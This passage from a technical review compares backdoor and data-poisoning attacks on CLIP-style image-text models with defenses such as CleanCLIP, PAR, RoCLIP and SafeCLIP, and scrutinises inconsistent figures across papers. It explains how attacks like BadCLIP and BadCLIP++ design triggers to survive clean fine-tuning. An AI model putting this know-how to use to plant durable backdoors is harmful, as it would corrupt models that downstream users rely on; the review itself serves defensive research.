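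As with the similar fine-tuning experiments described at the start, the poison rate is either 0.3% or below 0.0004%, depending on the denominator. The first figure would rank this attack far below a pretraining attack that needs 0.0025%, and the second would rank it above every attack in the tables. Neither ranking means much, because fine-tuning and pretraining differ in more than the amount of poison. The learning rate was 500 times lower than in pretraining, and Bansal and colleagues assume an attacker who poisons a public model and uploads it again, not one who plants pairs on the web.

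The distinction matters more now because many recent papers start from pretrained models. *GARD* (2026), a defense paper, tests six attacks on OpenAI's released encoders. Chen and colleagues test nine attacks at a 0.5% poison rate, and their clean accuracies suggest they also used a pretrained model.

Chen and colleagues' figures also show how numbers can lose their context when later papers repeat them. They say their 0.5% poison rate follows Bansal and colleagues, who used 0.05% in their main pretraining experiments and 0.3% in fine-tuning, but never 0.5%. Their ASR for an undefended clean-label attack is 83.58%, exactly what Bansal and colleagues measured on a model trained from scratch that had a third of the clean accuracy of Chen and colleagues' model. Seven of their false-positive rates for two detection methods match Huang and colleagues' to the second decimal, although Huang and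 colleagues used lower poison rates and a looser detection threshold.

Such exact matches are very unlikely to be coincidences. Chen and colleagues write that they reran the competing defenses under the same settings, but some of the numbers probably come from the earlier papers. Until someone clears this up, their table shouldn't count as an independent replication.

### An attack on image search

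In an influential 2022 fine-tuning study, the source of the sheep-caption and airplane-photo experiments mentioned earlier, Yang, He and colleagues tried to corrupt image search results without using a trigger. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP for ten epochs and tested three attacks: linking captions of one class to a single picture, linking them to a whole class of pictures, and linking two such pairs of classes at once.

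When the attack targeted a single airplane picture at a poison rate of 0.08%, that picture appeared in the top ten for 97% of test captions about sheep, and its average rank improved from 79 to about 2. Linking sheep captions to airplanes in general worked nearly as well, even though the test images were new to the model. On COCO, an attack that linked boats to dogs with 1,420 pairs (0.24%) put a dog in the top ten for only 52% of boat captions. The COCO test used a pool of 3,900 images, which may have made the top ten harder to reach.

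The choice of baseline changes how large these effects look. When Yang, He and colleagues searched with randomly chosen captions, an airplane appeared in the top ten 20% of the time, compared with 3% when they gave the sheep captions to the original model. The second baseline is better because it uses the same queries as the attack.

Their study also systematically tests how the choice of target class affects the attack, which the backdoor papers do not. They ran the attack on every combination of the 20 classes in one dataset. An image of the target class usually ranked around tenth or better, but the attack was clearly less effective when the target was "person". They attribute this to the many photos of other things that also show people, which give the model more truthful examples of what a person looks like. If the same holds for backdoors, a target like banana, which rarely appears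 in photos of other things, would make attacks look stronger than they are for a typical class.

None of these results can go into a table of ASRs, because the attack has no trigger to add to a test image. Chen and colleagues include it in their table anyway, as mmPoison, with an ASR of 17.79% on ImageNet, the lowest of their nine attacks. But that figure measures something the attack wasn't designed to do.

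### No common benchmark

There appears to be no shared benchmark suite for poisoning attacks on contrastive image-text pretraining. Supervised image classifiers have had one since 2022, BackdoorBench, which runs many attacks and defenses under the same conditions. Each CLIP paper uses its own test, usually adapted from an earlier paper's setup.

Some conventions have spread this way. Many papers train or fine-tune on CC3M, test zero-shot classification on ImageNet, and use "banana" as the target. *GARD*, like Bansal and colleagues, excludes images of the target class when computing ASR. But *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses "umbrella" as the target, and epochs, optimizers, triggers and poison rates also vary from paper to paper.

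Surveys can't make up for this by collecting published numbers. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) lists the success rate of Carlini and Terzis's attack as above 90%, whereas the original paper reports about 50% at a poison rate of 0.01%. Its comparison omits the poison rate and training setup, so a reader can't notice the discrepancy.

Huang and colleagues' public code is the most practical starting point for a benchmark because it covers many attacks with one training recipe. But anyone who runs it on CC3M today will download a different set of images than they used. A dataset that stores its images centrally, such as *Public Domain 12M*, would avoid this problem, though none of the studies compared above used one for pretraining.

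## Does fine-tuning on clean pairs remove the backdoor?

Pretraining a replacement model is expensive, so defenders who suspect a backdoor usually fine-tune the existing model briefly on clean pairs instead. This often removes most of a simple backdoor, but how well it works depends on the pretraining loss, the trigger, and how much clean accuracy the defender will give up.

### How CleanCLIP works

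Bansal and colleagues proposed CleanCLIP, the best-known method of this kind, in 2023. They reasoned that a backdoor links a pattern in images to a word in captions, and that training the image and text encoders separately, each on its own kind of data, should weaken the link.

The defender needs the poisoned model and some clean pairs, but doesn't need to know the trigger. Bansal and colleagues used 100,000 pairs from CC3M, about 3% of the dataset. At each step, the training program draws a batch of 64 pairs and makes an altered copy of every image and caption. AutoAugment, a collection of strong distortions such as rotations and color changes, alters the images. A tool called EDA alters the captions by swapping, inserting, deleting or replacing words. The program then computes the usual contrastive loss and a second, self-supervised loss:

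$$
\mathcal{L}_{SS} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)
$$

The tilde marks the embedding of an altered copy. The first sum is small when each image is much more similar to its own altered copy than to the altered copies of other images. The second sum works the same way for captions. No term compares an image with a caption. CleanCLIP minimizes a weighted total of the two losses,

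$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{SS}
$$

with both weights normally set to 1. Ten epochs come to about 15,600 updates, roughly 1% of the number in pretraining.

The clean pairs contain no triggers, so neither loss acts directly on a triggered image. Fine-tuning affects the backdoor only through other changes in the encoders, which makes it hard to predict which backdoors will disappear.

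### Neither loss works alone

Bansal and colleagues tested CleanCLIP on four models, each pretrained on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs. The table gives ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets. Many papers call the patch attack BadNet.

| Fine-tuning loss | Patch | Blended | WaNet | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.94% (19.06%) | 99.45% (18.33%) | 99.17% (18.83%) | 83.58% (19.33%) |
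| Contrastive only | 99.8% (18.49%) | 99.0% (17.83%) | 98.0% (17.87%) | 70.12% (18.43%) |
| Self-supervised only | 0.9% (13.05%) | 0.5% (11.09%) | 0.02% (12.79%) | 0.9% (13.43%) |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.46% (18.10%) | 9.8% (18.14%) | 0.1% (18.69%) | 11.08% (18.99%) |

Fine-tuning on clean pairs with the contrastive loss alone leaves the backdoor almost intact. The poisoned model already matches clean images with their captions about as well as a clean model does, so more training on clean pairs changes it little.

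Fine-tuning with the self-supervised loss alone nearly eliminates the backdoor, but the model also loses 30 to 40% of its clean accuracy. That loss doesn't keep images close to their captions, so the image and text encoders become misaligned, and the link between dog photos and the word "dog" weakens along with the link between the patch and "banana". Adding the contrastive loss preserves the useful links. CleanCLIP, which uses both losses, lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in all four tests.

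CleanCLIP changed the embeddings as intended. For the Blended backdoor, it raised the similarity between a photo and its triggered copy from 0.19 to about 0.72, close to a clean model's 0.80.

An ASR of 10% is still 100 times the rate of random guessing among 1,000 classes. For Blended, ASR fell steadily as Bansal and colleagues raised the weight on the self-supervised loss, λ₂, from 0.5 to 8, with little change in clean accuracy. With λ₂ at 8, the patch attack's ASR after cleaning was 7.7% for 1,500 poisoned pairs, 3.66% for 300 and 2.38% for 75. CleanCLIP did best at the two smaller counts, which are the most relevant to an attacker who plants pairs on the web.

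### Fewer clean pairs, or pairs from another source

After fine-tuning on 10,000 clean pairs, the patch attack still had an ASR of 53%. Its ASR was 50.32% with 50,000 pairs and 10.46% with 100,000. For the clean-label attack, which also uses a patch, the ASR at the same three sizes was 27.52%, 20.28% and 11.08%. WaNet was almost entirely removed even with 10,000 pairs. Bansal and colleagues conclude that visible patches are harder to remove from a model than faint changes to the whole image.

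Removing the backdoor may have taken 100,000 pairs partly because the larger set gave the model more training. If all three runs lasted ten epochs, the model fine-tuned on 10,000 pairs received only a tenth as many updates as the one fine-tuned on 100,000. Fine-tuning on the 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs would separate the effect of more data from the effect of more updates. The results are also noisy. Blended had its lowest ASR, 1.74%, with 50,000 pairs, and its ASR with 100,000 pairs is 9.8% in one of the paper's tables and 7.2% in another.

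A defender may not have clean pairs from the same source as the pretraining data. When Bansal and colleagues cleaned the CC3M models with 100,000 pairs from COCO or from SBU Captions, a collection of captioned photos, average clean accuracy fell from about 19% to 15%. The patch attack's ASR was 29.31% with COCO and 2.5% with SBU, while Blended's was 0% with COCO and 19.74% with SBU. These were the best results from a search over settings. A real defender couldn't run the same search, because measuring ASR requires the trigger.

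### Fine-tuning on labeled images

A defender who needs only a classifier for a fixed set of classes can use the simpler method of fine-tuning the image encoder on labeled images. Bansal and colleagues trained the poisoned encoder for ten epochs on 50,000 labeled ImageNet images, 50 per class. ASR fell to zero for the patch, Blended and WaNet attacks, and to 0.17% for the clean-label attack. It stayed below 0.2% for patch backdoors made with 75 or 300 poisoned pairs.

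The new classifier layer alone can't explain this, because the patch attack still had an ASR of about 90% under a linear probe, which leaves the encoder frozen. Supervised fine-tuning also changes the encoder. For Blended, the similarity between a photo and its triggered copy rose to about 0.65.

This fine-tuning turns the model into an ImageNet classifier and loses zero-shot use, so a user who wants a new class has to collect labeled images and train again. The training doesn't use the text encoder, so nothing keeps the changed image embeddings aligned with it. Clean accuracy rose to about 41%, but this isn't comparable with the earlier 19%, which the model reached without training on ImageNet labels.

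### When pretraining already used both losses

SLIP and several other pretraining methods add a self-supervised loss to CLIP's contrastive loss because it can improve zero-shot accuracy. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (2023, final version 2025), Verma, Bhatt and colleagues asked whether CleanCLIP still works on models trained this way.

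They pretrained two models on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs, and two on 6 million pairs from CC12M (which they call CC6M) with 3,000 poisoned pairs. The poison rate was 0.05% for both datasets. On each dataset, they trained one model with the contrastive loss alone and the other with the two losses that CleanCLIP uses. The trigger was a patch of random noise, and every model had an ASR above 99%.

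Verma and colleagues then ran CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs for 20 epochs at many learning rates, and measured accuracy and ASR after every epoch. They counted a model as clean if its ASR was at most 5%, and reported the most accurate clean model.

| Pretraining data | Pretraining loss | Clean accuracy before | Best clean accuracy with ASR of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | contrastive | 16.00% | 16.49% |
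| CC3M | contrastive and self-supervised | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| CC6M | contrastive | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| CC6M | contrastive and self-supervised | 23.86% | 13.05% |

Cleaning did not reduce the contrastive models' accuracy. The CC6M model pretrained with both losses lost 45% of its accuracy, even though Verma and colleagues tried 23 learning rates on it and only 12 on its contrastive counterpart. The 23 runs of 20 epochs each produced 460 candidate models, and they picked the best one with full knowledge of the trigger, so a defender without that knowledge would do worse.

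They also tried using twice as many clean pairs, fine-tuning for up to 100 epochs, and weighting the self-supervised loss up to eight times as heavily. In other attempts, they penalized large model weights, or shrank the weights and added noise to them before cleaning. Some of these changes improved the trade-off between accuracy and ASR, but none removed the backdoor without greatly reducing accuracy.

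A natural explanation is that a model pretrained with the self-supervised loss already does well on that loss with the backdoor in place, so applying the same loss again changes little. Verma and colleagues tested this by adding a third loss, based on sorting images into 1,000 groups. Cleaning still failed, and they concluded that the stronger pretraining had implanted the backdoor more firmly. Their test is weak evidence against the first explanation, because the loss they added may have been a poor choice.

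Batch size also confounds the comparison. The contrastive models trained in batches of 256 and the others in batches of 128, so the others received twice as many updates per epoch. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Bansal and colleagues also pretrained in batches of 128, with the contrastive loss alone, and CleanCLIP reduced their ASR to about 10%. But each condition in the table is a single model, and repeating the comparison with equal batch sizes would make the result more secure.

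The pattern held in other settings. With a Transformer as the image encoder, reaching an ASR of 5% lowered clean accuracy by 30% after contrastive pretraining and by 41% after pretraining with both losses. For a clean-label attack on CC6M, clean accuracy rose by 10% for the contrastive model and fell by 16% for the model pretrained with both losses. All four figures are relative to the accuracy before cleaning. Bansal and colleagues found that pretraining with both losses blocked the clean-label attack on CC3M almost completely, with an ASR of 0.01%, but Verma and colleagues measured 88.01% on CC6M. The extra loss therefore can't be relied on as protection during pretraining either.

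Verma and colleagues recommend pretraining with the contrastive loss alone so that cleaning remains possible, even though this lowers accuracy somewhat. This is reasonable advice for someone who expects to use CleanCLIP, but less compelling if another cleaning method works whether or not other losses were added.

### When to stop, and how clean the pairs must be

It is hard for a defender to know when to stop fine-tuning because they can't measure ASR. In the runs Verma and colleagues plotted for the contrastive CC6M model, accuracy stayed high and ASR settled at a low value, so a defender could train for as long as the budget allowed and keep the last model. For the model pretrained with both losses, the best version appeared partway through, and further training could lower accuracy and bring the backdoor back.

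Removing the backdoor also requires almost perfectly clean pairs. Verma and colleagues left five poisoned pairs among the 100,000, a rate of 0.005%. After contrastive pretraining, the models that kept their accuracy had an ASR of around 30 to 50%. After pretraining with both losses, the CC6M model had to lose about 80% of its accuracy to reach an ASR of 5%, and no version of the CC3M model had an ASR below 90%. Five pairs give only 100 exposures over 20 epochs, but the model has already learned the trigger, so a little exposure is enough to preserve it.

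This rules out drawing the cleaning set at random from the data that may have poisoned the model. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 100,000 pairs contains ten poisoned pairs on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 22,000. Even at 0.0025%, the lowest rate Bansal and colleagues tested, the chance is only about 8%. A defender needs pairs from a more trustworthy source, but the COCO and SBU results suggest that switching sources can reduce accuracy.

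### What cleaning does to OpenAI's CLIP

Bansal and colleagues also ran CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs on the OpenAI model they had poisoned by fine-tuning. ASR fell from 94.6% to 17%. Clean accuracy was 59.6% in the original model, 58.4% after poisoning and 57% after cleaning.

Three later papers report similar tests. One is *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024), which introduces a competing defense. The table compares their results for a patch of random noise on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model.

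| Study | Poisoned pairs in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy before and after cleaning | ASR after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 1,500 of 500,000 | 58.4%, 57% | 17% |
| *BadCLIP++* | 1,500 of 500,000 | 58.7%, 53.7% | 17.1% |
| Singh and colleagues | 2,000 of 400,000 | 57.5%, 53.0% | 14.5% |
| Verma and colleagues | 3,000 of 6 million | 60.3%, about 50% | at most 5% |

The setups differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. Still, no method in the table brought the attack success rate close to zero without losing several points of accuracy.

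Singh and colleagues found a steep trade-off between preserving clean accuracy and lowering ASR when they ran CleanCLIP on a model backdoored with a different, striped patch and changed only the learning rate. At 0.00001, clean accuracy was 55.5% and ASR was 89.1%. Doubling the rate gave 53.0% and 62.3%, and tripling it gave 49.8% and 16.8%. Someone could therefore make CleanCLIP look weak by reporting only the first setting, or strong by reporting only the last and omitting the accuracy.

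### Stripes, triangles and a watermark

Singh and colleagues designed the small patch of colored stripes and three other triggers to test whether CleanCLIP's effectiveness depends on the kind of pattern. They replaced the usual random noise with simple, regular shapes. The other triggers are the same stripes laid very faintly over the whole picture, a pattern of pale triangles, and the word "Watermarked" in red.

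The paper that introduced the PAR method tuned CleanCLIP's settings on the striped-patch trigger, then used the same settings against every trigger. CleanCLIP and PAR both lowered clean accuracy from about 57% to about 53%.

| Trigger | ASR before cleaning | After CleanCLIP | After PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Patch of stripes | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Blended noise | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
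| Blended stripes | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Blended triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| "Watermarked" text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

Structured triggers survived CleanCLIP far more often than noise did. They require neither model access nor optimization, so an attacker who can only plant pairs could use them. However, these experiments used a poison rate of 0.5% of a fine-tuning set, so they provide little evidence about how the same triggers would fare at 0.01% in pretraining.

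Singh and colleagues suspect that CleanCLIP removes triggers that resemble its own image distortions. To test this, they added stripes to the distortions. ASR fell from 61.8% to 0.1% for blended stripes, but only from 42.4% to 34.6% for the watermark. The experiment shows that the choice of distortions matters a great deal and that protection against one shape carries over poorly to another. It doesn't explain why CleanCLIP handles noise well. Singh and colleagues suggest that the distortions include random noise, but AutoAugment's standard operations are geometric and color changes.

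They go further and argue that the self-supervised loss contributes nothing, and that CleanCLIP works only when a high learning rate moves the weights far from where they started. Raising the weight of the self-supervised loss as high as 1,000 barely changed ASR for the striped patch. Yet Bansal and colleagues found that the contrastive loss alone left an ASR of 99.8% for a noise patch, while adding the self-supervised loss brought it to about 10%. The two findings are compatible if the self-supervised loss works against some triggers and not others, in which case a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't rely on it.

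How well CleanCLIP removes the backdoor also depends on the target class. With the striped patch, the attack success rate after CleanCLIP was 62.3% for banana, 37.7% for refrigerator and 72.9% for strawberry.

### Pushing the model away from its poisoned state

PAR, short for Perturb and Recover, makes no guess about the trigger. It keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and pushes the new model's embeddings away from the old ones, while the contrastive loss on clean pairs maintains accuracy. For a batch of N clean pairs, the average squared distance that the image embeddings have moved is

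$$
S_I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left\|I_j-I_j^{\text{old}}\right\|^2
$$

and S_T is the same quantity for captions. The full loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{1}[S_I\le c]\,S_I+\mathbf{1}[S_T\le c]\,S_T\right)
$$

Because of the minus sign, moving the embeddings away from their old positions lowers the loss until the distance exceeds the threshold c. Beyond that, only the contrastive loss remains, unless the embeddings drift back within the threshold. Singh and colleagues set c to 2.15. Since the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, this corresponds to an average similarity of about −0.08 between a picture's new and old embeddings. PAR therefore moves embeddings until they are, on average, roughly at right angles to where they were.

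The model can still classify images after such a large change because zero-shot classification depends only on the positions of image and caption embeddings relative to each other. For the same reason, a large change doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. If training reversed the sign of every image and caption embedding, the squared distance from the original embeddings would reach its maximum of 4, but every image-caption similarity would stay the same, including the one between the patched dog and "banana". This would fully satisfy PAR's loss, so the evidence that training doesn't do this is empirical.

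The evidence for PAR is fairly good. It had a lower attack success rate than CleanCLIP for every trigger in the table, with about the same clean accuracy and about the same computation per update. It also did better on a larger Transformer and on SigLIP, a relative of CLIP with a different loss. Singh and colleagues report that PAR still works when a little poison remains among the clean pairs.

PAR does not fully remove the backdoor. After cleaning, the striped patch still had an ASR of 42.4%, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points over three cleaning runs, and 50.1% on the smaller Transformer, ViT-B/32. Testing only classification can also make the backdoor seem mostly gone when it is not. For blended triangles on ViT-B/32, ASR in ImageNet classification fell to 15.9%, but when the model retrieved captions for a triggered COCO image, a banana caption still appeared in the top five 91.5%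 of the time.

Raising the threshold lowers ASR further but also reduces accuracy somewhat. Fine-tuning on synthetic pairs, whose images come from an image generator, had a similar effect. With 250,000 synthetic pairs, the striped patch's ASR on ViT-B/32 fell to 15.9%, and clean accuracy was 50.0% instead of 54.4%. The defender also wouldn't have to find 250,000 web pairs that no attacker has touched.

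Almost all of these tests poisoned the model during fine-tuning. In one exception, Singh and colleagues pretrained a model on 1 million CC3M pairs with a Blended trigger at a poison rate of 0.05%. PAR reduced its ASR from 91.3% to zero and raised its clean accuracy from 5.9% to 6.1%. This is encouraging, but the model still misclassified about 94% of clean images, so it is a poor stand-in for one that people would use.

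### Backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning

In most of these experiments, the attacker chose a trigger without planning for the cleanup. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who does plan for it. This attacker fine-tunes a clean CLIP model to implant the backdoor, then publishes the resulting model for others to download.

The attacker designs a trigger that the clean model already associates somewhat with the target, so implanting the backdoor requires only small changes to the weights. The trigger is also meant to make triggered pictures resemble real photos of the target in the model's embedding space. With an ordinary trigger, patched dog photos and real banana photos lie far apart in that space, so fine-tuning can change one group without affecting the other. If they lie close together, training on correctly captioned banana photos helps preserve the backdoor.

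*BadCLIP++*, the 2026 successor from some of the same researchers, adds protection for the backdoor to the attacker's own training. It clusters the triggered embeddings tightly and steers the weights toward a region where small changes barely affect the loss. The trigger looks like a small QR code, and the captions keep their original words alongside the target phrase, which makes their mismatch with the image less obvious.

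Researchers usually test both attacks with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000, a fine-tuning poison rate of 0.3%. *BadCLIP++* compares their ASR after four kinds of fine-tuning. CleanerCLIP is a variant of CleanCLIP with more carefully altered captions, and TSC is a defense based on symmetry constraints.

| Attack | No defense | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
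| Patch | 97.00% | 64.52% | 17.13% | 38.77% | 93.89% |
| Blended | 99.62% | 57.85% | 18.43% | 14.05% | 96.52% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% | 1.61% | 96.57% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.32% | 99.99% |

BadCLIP++ survived every defense in the table, although its 96.32% ASR contradicts the paper's abstract, which reports an ASR above 99.90% under all 19 defenses tested. BadCLIP is less durable than the CleanCLIP column suggests. Singh and colleagues showed in 2024 that CleanCLIP with better settings reduces BadCLIP's ASR to 40.1%, at nearly the same clean accuracy. They quote 89.6% as the original BadCLIP paper's result, so the newer table probably repeats that figure. PAR reduced BadCLIP's ASR to 30.4%, and CleanerCLIP almost eliminated the backdoor.

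*BadCLIP++* also gives a proof that fine-tuning on clean data won't weaken the backdoor, but the proof assumes that the updates are small and the weights stay within a limited region around the poisoned model. PAR is designed to move the model's embeddings far from their poisoned state, so it may well violate these assumptions. PAR isn't among the four fine-tuning defenses in the comparison, and testing it would be the most informative next experiment.

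A high ASR after cleaning may also overstate how well these backdoors persist. The ideal trigger for BadCLIP would fool a clean model without any poisoning, and we shouldn't expect fine-tuning on clean pairs to remove a weakness the model had before the attack. *BadCLIP++* leaves the clean model's ASR blank in its main results, so they don't show how much of the ASR comes from the poison.

Neither attack closely matches the case of an attacker who plants a few hundred pairs on the web and has no control over training. Liang and colleagues write that BadCLIP would also work as ordinary data poisoning, and *BadCLIP++* gives this some support. It reports a test in which poisoned pairs made with one CLIP model were used to poison another with a different image encoder, without the special training losses. The second model had an ASR of 98.74% under a linear probe, compared with 0.05% for an ordinary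 patch. The test had no cleaning step, so it doesn't show that a backdoor planted without control over training would survive cleaning.

### Defenses against an attacker who knows them

A defense that works on standard triggers may fail once attackers know how it operates, as CleanCLIP did with stripes. Singh and colleagues tested PAR for this weakness by cleaning a poisoned model with it, poisoning the model again and running PAR a second time. Since PAR pushes a model away from its latest poisoned state, the second run might have pushed this one back to the earlier poisoned state. Instead, it removed the backdoor completely.

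This test was fairly easy for PAR because the trigger was blended stripes, whose ASR PAR had already reduced to 0.1%. A determined attacker would start with the striped patch, which PAR handles worst. An attacker who controlled the training could also look for a backdoor that survives when all the embeddings move together, since PAR's loss doesn't penalize that outcome.

Other recent defenses try to find the trigger before removing it. Class-wise prompt tuning, proposed in 2025, reconstructs a likely trigger and then adjusts the text prompts for each class without changing the encoders. InverTune, from the same year, first infers which class the attacker is targeting, then reconstructs a trigger and fine-tunes the model against it. Unlike CleanCLIP, neither relies on a fixed set of distortions, but both depend on reconstructing the real trigger closely enough. They should therefore be tested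 against triggers chosen to be hard to reconstruct, since a low ASR against patches and blended noise doesn't show that they would stop such an attack.

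## Can CLIP be pretrained on poisoned data without learning the attack?

Fine-tuning repairs a model after an attack has worked, and it needs clean pairs. A pretraining defense changes the training itself to keep the false link from forming, and it needs neither clean pairs nor knowledge of the trigger. But only someone who controls the original training can use such a defense, as *GARD* notes about SafeCLIP.

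The simplest approach is to train with CleanCLIP's two losses from the start. In 2023, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tried this on 100,000 CC3M pairs, with 15 poisoned pairs for targeted attacks and 150 for a patch backdoor. The targeted ASR fell from 75% to 25%, but the backdoor ASR stayed at 49%. Their method, RoCLIP, reduced both to zero in the same test.

### RoCLIP gives images borrowed captions

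RoCLIP keeps a pool of caption embeddings about 2% of the size of the dataset, or roughly 20,000 captions for 1 million pairs. Most epochs use the ordinary contrastive loss. In every K-th epoch, with K normally set to 3, the training program ignores each image's own caption and picks the most similar one in the pool:

$$
m(j)=\arg\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\langle I_j,T_p\rangle
$$

It then computes the usual loss with the borrowed caption T_m(j) in place of T_j. The captions borrowed by the other images in the batch serve as mismatches. After each batch, that batch's own captions enter the pool and the oldest ones leave, so the pool keeps changing. (The loss formula printed in the paper lacks a logarithm and a minus sign in one half, almost certainly by mistake.)

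In both kinds of epoch, the program also randomly alters every image and caption. It crops, flips, recolors and blurs the images, and it edits the captions much as CleanCLIP does.

In a matching epoch, a clean photo of a dog is usually paired with another caption about dogs, so replacing its caption does little harm to the model. A patched photo of a dog captioned as a banana should also be paired with a dog caption, as long as the model hasn't yet connected the patch with bananas. Training on that pair then moves the image's embedding back toward those of dog captions.

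The method therefore depends on timing, because if the false link has already formed, the closest caption in the pool will be about bananas and matching will strengthen the attack. With 150 poisoned pairs among 1 million, a pool of 20,000 captions would hold about nine honest banana captions and three poisoned ones, so an image of a dog with the patch would have banana captions to match.

With K = 3, RoCLIP trains on the original captions, including the poisoned ones, in 16 of the 24 epochs, so it removes only a third of the model's exposures to the poisoned captions. Most of its effect must come from the matching epochs undoing what the model learns in the ordinary epochs, or from the random alterations.

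Yang and colleagues ran their main test on 1 million CC3M pairs. RoCLIP cut the ASR of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5%, though this test used only 16 target images and one model. It cut the ASR of a patch backdoor, planted with 150 pairs, from 78% to 0%. In smaller tests on 100,000 pairs, the ASR was 0.33% for Blended, 0.67% for WaNet and 0% for a clean-label attack.

They also tested much heavier targeted poisoning, with matching in every second epoch instead of every third. The attack success rate was 0% at poison rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, and 12.5% at 1%, while an undefended model misclassified every target. The poison rates seem to count only the pairs for a single target image. If the model was poisoned for 16 targets, as in the main test, the total amount of poison would have been 16 times as high.

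### How much does augmentation do alone?

These random alterations, called augmentation, nearly stop a patch attack without any pool, as described earlier. In the same test on 100,000 pairs, Yang and colleagues also tried the pool alone and the pool with augmentation. They planted 15 poisoned pairs for targeted attacks.

| Training | Targeted ASR | Patch ASR | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | Linear probe, CIFAR-100 |
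|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% | 37.4% |
| Augmentation only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% | 48.4% |
| Pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% | 36.5% |
| Both (RoCLIP) | 0% | 0% | 67.1% | 39.6% |

Augmentation alone did about as well against the patch as the full method. Cropping can remove a patch in the corner, but a trigger that covers the whole image would survive it. The paper doesn't test augmentation alone against Blended or WaNet, so we can't tell how much the pool contributes against those attacks.

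The pool mattered more for targeted poisoning. A cropped photo of a particular dog still shows most of that dog, so augmentation does less to hide what the attacker wants the model to memorize. Even here, the pool beat augmentation by only 12.5 percentage points, which would be two images out of 16.

The table also shows that augmentation raised linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10.8 points, and adding the pool then lowered it by 5.8. On CIFAR-100, augmentation raised accuracy by 11 points and the pool reduced it by 8.8. RoCLIP is therefore more accurate than ordinary CLIP on both datasets, but less accurate than CLIP trained with the same augmentation.

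### SafeCLIP separates safe pairs from risky ones

The same three researchers, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, proposed a second defense, SafeCLIP. They had found that at a poison rate of 0.01%, one epoch of ordinary training is enough to make poisoned pairs look like clean ones. They therefore try to set the poisoned pairs aside before the contrastive loss can act on them at full strength. The method has five steps:

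1. For five epochs, the image encoder trains only on images and the text encoder only on captions. Each learns to recognize altered copies of its own inputs. No loss compares an image with a caption, so this stage can't link a patched dog to the word "banana".
2. The program applies the ordinary contrastive loss once to every pair, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This brings large groups together, such as dog photos and dog captions, but barely affects isolated false pairs.
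3. It measures the similarity of every image to its caption and uses a mixture model to divide the pairs into a safe set and a risky set.
4. It trains on the safe pairs with the contrastive loss and augmentation. Risky images and risky captions continue to train separately.
5. After each epoch, it ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by one percentage point of the dataset.

The mixture model in the third step treats the similarities as draws from two overlapping bell curves. If the curve with the higher mean has weight π₁, mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, the probability that a pair with similarity s_i belongs to it is

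$$
p_i=\frac{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}
$$

Only pairs with p_i above 0.9 enter the first safe set. On CC3M, these pairs made up 17.8% of the data, and very few of them were poisoned. If the safe set grows by one percentage point per epoch, about a third of the pairs would still be outside it after 48 epochs.

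When a model trains on images alone, pictures that share a patch, or copies of the same target image, can form a tight cluster of their own. SafeCLIP counters this by replacing each image with its nearest neighbor in a changing pool, then comparing that neighbor with an altered copy of the original image. It does the same with captions. Without this step, the targeted ASR rose from 0% to 12.5% on 1 million CC3M pairs and to 25% on two smaller datasets. Removing the risky pairs from training entirely also raised it to 12.5% on all three datasets.

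The table gives the ASR for models trained on CC3M with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Attack | Poison rate | Ordinary CLIP | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 0.05% | 93.75% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch | 0.05% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean-label | 0.15% | 58.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Blended | 0.15% | 100% | 0% | 0.3% |
| WaNet | 0.15% | 96% | 0% | 0% |

These poison rates are 5 to 15 times the 0.01% that can be enough for a patch backdoor, so this was not an easy test for either defense. Both worked almost perfectly on CC3M, where accuracy is the only reason to prefer SafeCLIP based on these results. On Visual Genome, a dataset of photos with detailed descriptions, 37.5% of the targeted attacks succeeded against RoCLIP and none succeeded against SafeCLIP.

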